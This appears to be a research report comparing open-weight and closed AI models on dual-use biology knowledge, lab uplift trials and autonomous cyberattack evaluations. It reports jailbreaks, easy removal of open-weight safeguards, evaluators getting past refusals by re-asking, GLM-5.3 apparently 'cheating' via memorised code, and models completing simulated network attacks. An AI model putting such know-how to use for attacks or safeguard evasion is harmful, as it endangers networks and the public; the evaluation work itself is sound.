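Saturation explains part of the contrast in CAISI's results, but not all of it. GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 4 points on GPQA Diamond and 19 points on ExploitBench, but the leads are much closer when converted into odds, at factors of 2.0 and 2.5. (ExploitBench gives partial credit, so the odds are only a rough guide there.) On FrontierScience, where no model scored above 83%, GPT-5.5's odds were only 1.3 times GLM-5.2's, compared with 3.7 times on the hacking exercises in CTF-Archive. When GLM-5.2 is compared with Mythos Preview, the factors are 1.2 and 1.7 on the two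 science tests and 2.9 and 4.9 on the two cyber tests. Open-weight models therefore still trail less in scientific knowledge than in hacking after the adjustment, although the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory to test which biology questions still distinguish between models, and found that many no longer do. The questions that still do are difficult, and recent progress has been concentrated among tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risks. A benchmark's average score can therefore hide the most important progress. If 80% of the questions are already easy for every model, a jump from 20% to 60% on the rest raises the overall score by only 8 points.

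Leaked questions create the opposite problem of inflated scores. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include published tests and their answers. If a share *f* of the questions has leaked and the model has memorised the answers, while it would get a share *p* of the other questions right, its score is:

score = f + (1 − f) × p

A model that would get 60% of unseen questions right scores 72% if 30% of the test has leaked and it has memorised those answers. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a memorised answer is still partly informative, because the model holds that fact and could repeat it to a user. But the score no longer indicates how much the model knows about the rest of the subject.

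Public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, and software engineering offers a possible example. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a test that CAISI has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Leaked answers may explain only some of the difference between the two results, or none of it, because PortBench also involves a different task, rewriting whole programs in another language. Still, the same problem could affect a biology test whose questions are on the internet.

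One remedy is to keep the test questions private, which also avoids publishing hazardous material. Developers already share the Virology Capabilities Test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But secrecy makes results harder to check. Epoch AI complains that many companies explain the methods and results of their biology evaluations so poorly that outsiders cannot tell what the evaluations measure. A developer could usually keep the questions secret and still publish the format, the human baseline and the scores.

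### Refusals

A test can underestimate a model's knowledge because markers often count refusals as wrong answers. Suppose a model could answer 80% of the questions correctly but refuses a quarter of all questions, spread evenly over the test. It scores 60%, but would score 80% if someone modified it to stop refusing.

In an extreme case of this problem, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, while GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. This difference affects what ordinary users can get from the two models, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 knows more.

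CAISI's results look different at first, probably because of how it worded its requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyber requests in which CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added a *jailbreak*, a prompt that tries to get around a model's safeguards. But the model never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve developing attacks without an openly malicious purpose, and an attacker can leave the purpose out of a request too.

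In biology, GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US models, and in more detail. CAISI rated these answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer could score as well as a detailed right one. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, which shows that a model can comply without giving all the information it holds.

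*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by the software company LatchBio, argues that models' readiness to refuse disrupts ordinary research, and it introduces a benchmark that measures capability and refusal together. A model that refuses almost everything in biology would look safe on a test of refusals alone, but it would be of little use to biologists and might know as much as any other model. According to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, two papers demonstrate that refusals in this field "tell you almost nothing".

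A high refusal rate offers particularly little reassurance about open-weight models. Guerra's team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from the models it tested, and CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Estimates of the risk from a release should therefore be based on what the model can answer once the refusals are gone. CAISI didn't test any versions with the refusals removed, so refusals may have lowered some of its capability scores, though probably not by much on general science questions.

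### Comparison with web search

Early sceptics of biological risk from AI argued that a chatbot could only tell people what they could already find with a search engine. But Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a stark difference between getting all the information put together in one answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Both can be right about different questions, since a search engine does nearly as well as a model when the answer is a well-known fact on one page.

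Most knowledge tests report how well a model does alone, sometimes next to a score for experts, so they do not measure how much the model adds to what people can find with a search engine. A better design would give the same questions to two groups of people with similar training, one with only a search engine and the other with the model as well. If the first group scored 50% on a recall test and the second scored 60%, the model's contribution would be 10 points, even if the model alone scored 90%. Without the search-only group, a reader might mistake that 90% for the model's contribution.

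Test creators can partly make up for a missing control group by choosing questions whose answers are hard to find by searching, as SecureBio did for the virology test. A correct answer then probably goes beyond what a quick search would find. But how hard an answer is to find depends on who is searching. Unlike a virologist, a beginner may not know the right search terms or which papers to trust.

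The control group is becoming harder to define, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. A person in a "search-only" group may be using a language model without choosing to. Evaluators have to block these answers to isolate the effect of a model, but should probably leave them in if they want a realistic baseline.

A model's score when tested alone also does not show how much of its knowledge reaches the person using it. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to language models were substantially more accurate than novices with only the internet. But the novices with language models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times, while the latest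 models scored at least 55% on their own. The novices may have used older models, which would account for some of the gap. The rest would be knowledge that the models had and the novices failed to get out of them or did not trust.

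## Does access to that knowledge make people more able to do harm?

On some computer-based biology tasks, access to language models makes novices several times more likely to answer correctly. The evidence that models help novices in physical laboratories is much weaker. In the only large laboratory trial, which ran in summer 2025, novices with models did no better overall than novices with ordinary internet access, but so few people finished that the trial could not rule out that models double the success rate.

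### How an uplift trial works

*Uplift* is the improvement in a person's performance on a task when they have a model, compared with a control condition. Researchers measure it much as medical researchers test a drug. They assign participants at random to a group that can use the model or a control group with only ordinary internet access, give both groups the same task, and compare the results:

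uplift = success rate with the model / success rate without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is much more talented or motivated than the other, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

Researchers cannot ask participants to make a weapon, so they use a harmless *proxy task* that requires similar skills, such as producing a virus that does not cause disease. They also state in advance which result, the *primary endpoint*, will decide the main question. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever came out well. With 20 independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

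### The 2025 laboratory trial

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether novices could use that ability to get results in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, 77 of them assigned to use models and 76 to use only the internet.

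Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

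The control group could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, but filters blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group could use the same sources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, so if the models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to the group with models would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

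Several other results, however, slightly favored the group with models. That group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). They also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. But leaving out people who dropped out can unbalance groups that were comparable at the start.

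Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint. Using the same statistical model, they estimated that access multiplies the success rate for the whole core sequence by only 1.3, although a gain of 1.4 times on each of three tasks might be expected to compound to nearly threefold.

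### What the null result can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, and two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

A trial's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, roughly a tripling of the odds. The control group's completion rate turned out much lower, and they calculate that at that rate the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The null result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against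 a moderate one. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reaches a similar conclusion in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, expressing "some confidence there was not a large effect".

The result should still have surprised people who expected the models to help a lot. Before it came out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had forecast completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their risk estimate rose less than the uplift, which makes sense if laboratory work is only one of several obstacles.

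The trial may understate how much models could help an attacker in some ways and overstate it in others. Participants could not study outside their sessions, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image to them. A determined attacker could work for longer and learn to use the models better, although participants who used them more did not do better at growing cells. The trial also left out skilled biologists, who might benefit more than novices because they can tell when a model's advice is wrong. But participants had a stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project, so the trial may have missed difficulties an attacker would face.

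The models in the trial are also old. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only a few months on average, so by early 2026 they had probably matched the general capability of closed models from mid-2025. The trial's modest estimate is therefore a better guide to what open-weight models could add in early 2026 than to what the strongest ones add now.

### Written plans and computer-based tasks

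The first controlled studies tested planning on paper. In 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). OpenAI published a study of written biology tasks the same year. Both studies used models that are now obsolete.

Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights have since run a larger study, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups of non-experts. One group wrote attack plans using a search engine, another used a model, and the third wrote plans without the model and revised them with it the next day. The third group let the researchers measure whether a model improves an existing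 plan, as well as whether it helps create one. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from then scored each stage.

Some plans written with the model scored as high as an expert's for instruction quality. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift, a statistically significant and meaningful improvement over public tools, only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore give expert-level biological instructions without a confirmed improvement in the plans non-experts write with it.

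Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains. They gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology questions and problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task each, either with or without models. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

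The table shows some of these results alongside those of the laboratory trial. It gives average scores on the computer tasks and the share of participants who succeeded at the laboratory tasks.

| Task | Setting | Internet only (%) | Internet and models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Computer | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Questions about human pathogens | Computer | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| Designing DNA fragments | Computer | 16.7 | 77.8 |
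| Long virology design problem | Computer | 58.2 | 53.4 |
| Growing cells | Laboratory | 55.3 | 68.8 |
| All three core tasks | Laboratory | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the same comparison and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. One reason is that a model can write the text or code that answers a computer task, whereas a person in a laboratory still has to do the physical work. Zhang and colleagues report that the answers of participants with models often contained model-generated text, so the measured uplift partly reflects how well the model does by itself. As on the virology test, models working alone did better on a test of molecular biology (49.2%) than novices using them (25.3%), so many novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

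The long virology problem, the only computer task without uplift, suggests another reason. All participants received the paper the problem was based on, and the control group did as well as the group with models. Much of the models' value on other tasks may come from finding the right source and explaining it. But this result is less reliable than the others, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

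### Trials with open-weight and 2026 models

All the models named in these two uplift trials are closed models from 2025 or earlier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, 2026) instead describes a planning trial that compares two open-weight models from 2026, Beam (Reflection's first open-weight release) and Kimi K3. Twenty novices wrote plans with help from the models. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, and Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift in biology.

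Kimi K3 was already available when Beam came out, so Beam's release adds little risk if people do no better with it than with Kimi K3. But the trial is very small, and the company was testing its own product. In the company's safety tests, Beam also refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. If the novices used the standard version, Beam's low score may partly reflect safeguards that a person with the weights could remove.

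Reflection AI is running laboratory trials, but nobody appears to have published results from a laboratory uplift trial with an open-weight model, or with any model released in 2026. Estimates of how much current open-weight models help people with laboratory work therefore rely on trials of older closed models and on tests that don't involve a laboratory.

### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

A lack of hands-on skill (tacit knowledge) is a common explanation for the gap between results on written tests and in the laboratory. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, argues in Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, a textbook alone cannot teach someone why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it. If such skill is the main barrier and written advice cannot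 replace it, releasing a more knowledgeable model adds little biological risk.

Two RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), reject that reasoning in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they treat tacit knowledge as a requirement for making biological weapons. According to the blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), the core of their argument is that knowledge is tacit only while nobody can easily put it into words. A skill that seems tacit as a whole can be broken into smaller capabilities, and a model may be able to explain many of them.

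Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no real scientific training but learned from the internet how to do the difficult chemistry needed for a bomb. He had to solve unexpected problems as well as follow instructions. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory methods used with animal viruses.

Breivik's example shows that a motivated person can sometimes manage without a teacher. It is much weaker evidence about uplift, because he did it without AI. If people can learn these skills from the internet alone, the barrier is lower than many assume, but a model also has less to add. This is also a single case, which the researchers chose because he succeeded, so we can't tell from it how many people tried something similar and failed. His work was in chemistry, and living cells can fail in different ways.

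In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak sort everyday laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques such as pipetting take days with supervision and weeks without it. Running a whole procedure or recognising common faults takes weeks to months, while diagnosing an undocumented fault takes years. The scientists argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection. They point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter the synthetic biology competition iGEM each year. But iGEM students usually have mentors and a working laboratory, which an isolated attacker would lack.

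The laboratory trial supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge cell health from a mentor. Yet more than half of the control group succeeded within eight weeks, with no teacher and no AI. Models also helped most clearly with this task. They did not raise the completion rate for assembling DNA, which begins with choices that a person can make entirely on a computer. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

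Poor hands-on skill seems to explain fewer of the trial's failures than the original records suggested. Those records indicated that 56 participants with models had ordered the right DNA fragments, but only 12 (21%) went on to assemble the DNA correctly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio and RAND. They found that many participants had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

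The models often recommended the wrong fragments or method, and this bad advice was a large part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who ordered materials had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the wrong fragments may also have been less careful in the lab. Still, it suggests that a repeat of the trial with current models could find more uplift.

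A lack of hands-on skill remains an obstacle, though, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Participants in both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text. Better models can remove planning errors and practice can reduce execution errors, but eight weeks of practice was not enough for most participants to complete the harder tasks.

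Laboratory robots could take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents perform biological tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA, a step at which many novices in the laboratory trial failed. However, the demonstration covered only one procedure, and an attacker would still need access to a suitable robot.

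## How far can open-weight models act on their own?

The best open-weight models of late 2026 can sometimes complete an entire attack on a small simulated company network without human help, but much less reliably than the best closed models. The gap is smaller on short hacking tasks.

Most of the evidence is about hacking, because an evaluator can build a fake network, run an agent in it and measure how far the agent gets. Long biological projects and self-replication are harder to test safely, and there is much less evidence about how well current open-weight models would do at either.

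### How evaluators measure autonomy

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where the length is the time a skilled person would need. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is:

odds of success = (H / t)^b

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose *H* is four hours and *b* is 1. The model then has a 50% chance at a four-hour task, an 80% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. The model may need far less time than a person, so a four-hour horizon does not mean it works for four hours.

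Time horizons put different tasks on one scale, but they do not show why a model fails at longer tasks, which often require more specialised knowledge as well as more persistence. METR reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were roughly as capable of autonomous work as frontier models from late 2024. METR does not appear to have published time horizons for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, so the best evidence on these models comes from cybersecurity tests.

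Evaluators use two main kinds of cyber test. A narrow cyber task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The model can use tools and try several approaches, but it does not have to build on a long series of earlier successes. A cyber range does require this, because the agent has to take over one machine, use what it finds there to reach the next, and continue until it reaches the target.

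### GLM-5.2 on short tasks and long attacks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the fullest comparison of the two. AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 suit experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

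GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The range, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the most capable models at cyber tasks.

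Both open-weight models therefore fell further behind when the task was longer. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, but it found a broadly similar pattern on its other ranges.

The security company Irregular found a sharper contrast in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). GLM-5.2's technical depth on bounded tasks was comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in the CyScenarioBench suite, where all three closed models did better. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in, then failed to build on that progress in the remaining stages. It also solved nothing in a third suite, which sets open-ended research on real software, although some of its partial work there was relevant to real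 attacks. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 lacked sustained execution more than sophisticated technique.

These comparisons separate knowledge from autonomy better than a single cyber score. A low combined score could mean that a model doesn't know the techniques, or that it knows them but can't carry them out in sequence. The more steps a test involved, the older the closed model that GLM-5.2 could match. It did about as well as Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions, which require one answer each, but matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks and only Opus 4.5 on the range.

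The separation is imperfect, however. Science questions and hacking tasks cover different subjects, and the science test is nearly saturated. Narrow tasks also take some persistence, since 2.5 million tokens is about as much text as 20 novels. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used hacking exercises and exploit development but no cyber range. Its comparison of the model with Opus 4.6 agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks.

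### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2, whose weights came out about six weeks earlier. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on exploit development and The Last Ones.

For exploit development they used ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for each stage, from crashing the program, through reading and writing memory that should be off limits, to *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI's earlier report had GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so differences of a few points between reports mean little.)

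Kimi K3 earned all of its points in the earlier stages. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. With no successes in 41 tries, its true success rate on such tasks is probably below 7%.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

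One success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 45%, but it shows that an open-weight model can finish an attack of this length. The same model never produced a complete exploit for a browser, one of the world's best-defended programs. The Last Ones doesn't require anything that difficult, because its designers built in a path through the network for an agent to follow. Against a badly maintained network, persistence with ordinary techniques may matter more than sophisticated exploits.

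Real networks are harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no active defenders or defensive software and doesn't penalize an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. The agent also starts inside the network, so the test leaves out the work of getting in. An attacker with stolen login details could skip that work too, but most attackers don't have them for every target they want.

### Why the agents stall

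Small chances of failure add up over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an agent had one try at each, finishing 10% of runs would require a 93% chance of success per step. Finishing 65% of runs, about the rate of the best closed models, would require almost 99%. These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that an open-weight model could go from rarely finishing to usually finishing without a dramatic improvement at any single step.

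An agent that stops at step 11 may have run into a technique it cannot perform, or it may have lost track of its plan, forgotten an earlier finding or kept repeating a failed approach. AISI warns that its progress charts cannot show whether an agent lacked cyber skill or the general ability to plan and persist. An evaluator could partly settle this by starting fresh runs just before the step where a model usually stalls. If the model gets past that step easily, its problem was probably sustaining a long run.

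The answer affects how long a weakness is likely to last after a release. People with the weights could train a model to persist at long tasks, or write better software to track its plan. OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss also pointed to general weaknesses like these. A missing technique may be harder to supply if few people know it. In either case, a human attacker can step in where the agent gets stuck and then hand the work back. An agent that cannot finish alone may therefore still save a skilled person many hours, which counting only complete runs does not measure.

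AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks its set-up probably underestimates their capabilities slightly. Refusals had little effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but AISI got past these refusals by asking a few more times.

### GLM-5.3: the same base model with more training

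GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, allows an unusually direct comparison between knowledge and autonomy. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training. A model learns most of its factual knowledge before post-training, from huge amounts of text. Yet Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 is much better at long tasks and more than twice as good on exploitation benchmarks, and that its cyber capability developed faster than the company expected.

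Outside evaluators also found large gains. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On CyScenarioBench, where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built alternative connections through the network, coordinated work on several machines, and wrote and repaired its own scripts. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model.

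Three scenarios is a small number, and completing a scenario once is weak evidence of reliability. The best closed models also remain well ahead. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, although the tests were not identical.

The gap looks much smaller on exploit development. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), by Anthropic researchers, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced about five months earlier and kept from general release because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in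 focus*). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Kimi K3 had no successes in 41 tasks, compared with about five expected at GLM-5.3's rate of 12%, though the two evaluations may have used different set-ups.

On a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had not done so in any of them.

Anthropic also recorded how much human work one attack required. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. The smaller model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices and 20 minutes of human attention, or one minute for every 24 that the model worked. This is a better measure of autonomy than most benchmark scores because it shows how much labour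 the model replaced. However, the people involved were professional security researchers. A beginner might have needed much longer than 20 minutes, or might not have known which two flaws to combine.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own strongest models closed, so it has a commercial interest in presenting open-weight releases as dangerous. The Japanese evaluation and Irregular's results make it unlikely that the improvement over GLM-5.2 is an artefact of Anthropic's tests.

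The whole improvement can't be attributed to autonomy, because post-training can also teach hacking techniques or make a model better at drawing on knowledge it already had. Still, if one company could roughly double GLM-5.2's exploitation scores without changing the base model, a lack of stored facts cannot have been the main limit on those scores.

### Memorised code

Stored facts help models in some tests that seem to measure autonomous discovery. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that its researchers had planted in open-source software. Pogorelec reports that the model had reconstructed the original code from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs whose transcripts the researchers reviewed. Comparing the original with the altered version makes a planted flaw much easier to spot. The memorised code provided an early clue in some runs, but in others it only supported a finding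 that the model had already reached.

Irregular has seen closed models do this too, and cutting off internet access does not prevent it, because the models have memorised the code. An attacker looking for flaws in popular open-source software could benefit a little from that memorisation. But a model cannot have memorised a company's private code unless it leaked, so a test on well-known software probably overstates how well an agent would do on an unfamiliar target.

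### The size of the cyber lag

The published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity range from about four to seven months.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Type of evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
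| CAISI's parent agency, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Assessment of cyber capabilities | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |

The last estimate is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimates probably differ partly because they use different mixes of tests, and short tasks tend to give shorter lags. By Epoch AI's own measures, open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general capabilities, where they trail by four months on average.

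AISI's internal tests in 2025 put the cyber lag at six to ten months, so it seems to have shrunk. But lags in months can mislead when progress comes in jumps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest increases in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those increases. Anthropic's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 repeated the jump in exploit development within about five months, but the evidence that it has done so on long attacks is weaker.

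Marginal risk depends as much on how far a model improves on earlier open-weight models as on how far it trails closed ones. In science, GLM-5.2 barely improved on DeepSeek V4 Pro. In hacking, Kimi K3 raised the average on The Last Ones from step 11 to step 17 within weeks, and GLM-5.3 completed three multi-stage scenarios, up from none. Recent releases seem to have added more autonomy than knowledge to what attackers could already download, although the science tests are saturated and would show little improvement even if the models knew more.

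Nobody appears to have published independent cyber-range results yet for the newer models Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6. Moonshot tested the first two in-house, but only on exploiting software flaws, not on carrying out whole attacks.

### What the runs cost

Open-weight models are cheap enough that attackers could make many attempts. AISI calculated that a full run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

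A cheap run is of little use if the model always stalls early, so AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The open-weight model was cheaper in both pairs. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less than Opus 4.5 at $12.50.

These figures use developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker who rents or buys hardware would also have different costs.

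Cheap runs matter most when an agent succeeds only occasionally, because it can be tried repeatedly. If Kimi K3 really has a 10% chance of completing The Last Ones on each run, and the runs are independent, ten runs give it about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Correlated failures or detection would lower that chance.

### Long tasks in software and biology

GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 was also larger on long software engineering tasks than on short ones. Converted to odds, its score in CAISI's tests was 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the single fixes in SWE-bench Verified and about 5 times GLM-5.2's on the whole programs in PortBench, though leaked answers may explain some of this difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8% on PortBench, about the same as GLM-5.2, which suggests that GLM-5.2 did little to advance the open-weight state of the art on this kind of work.

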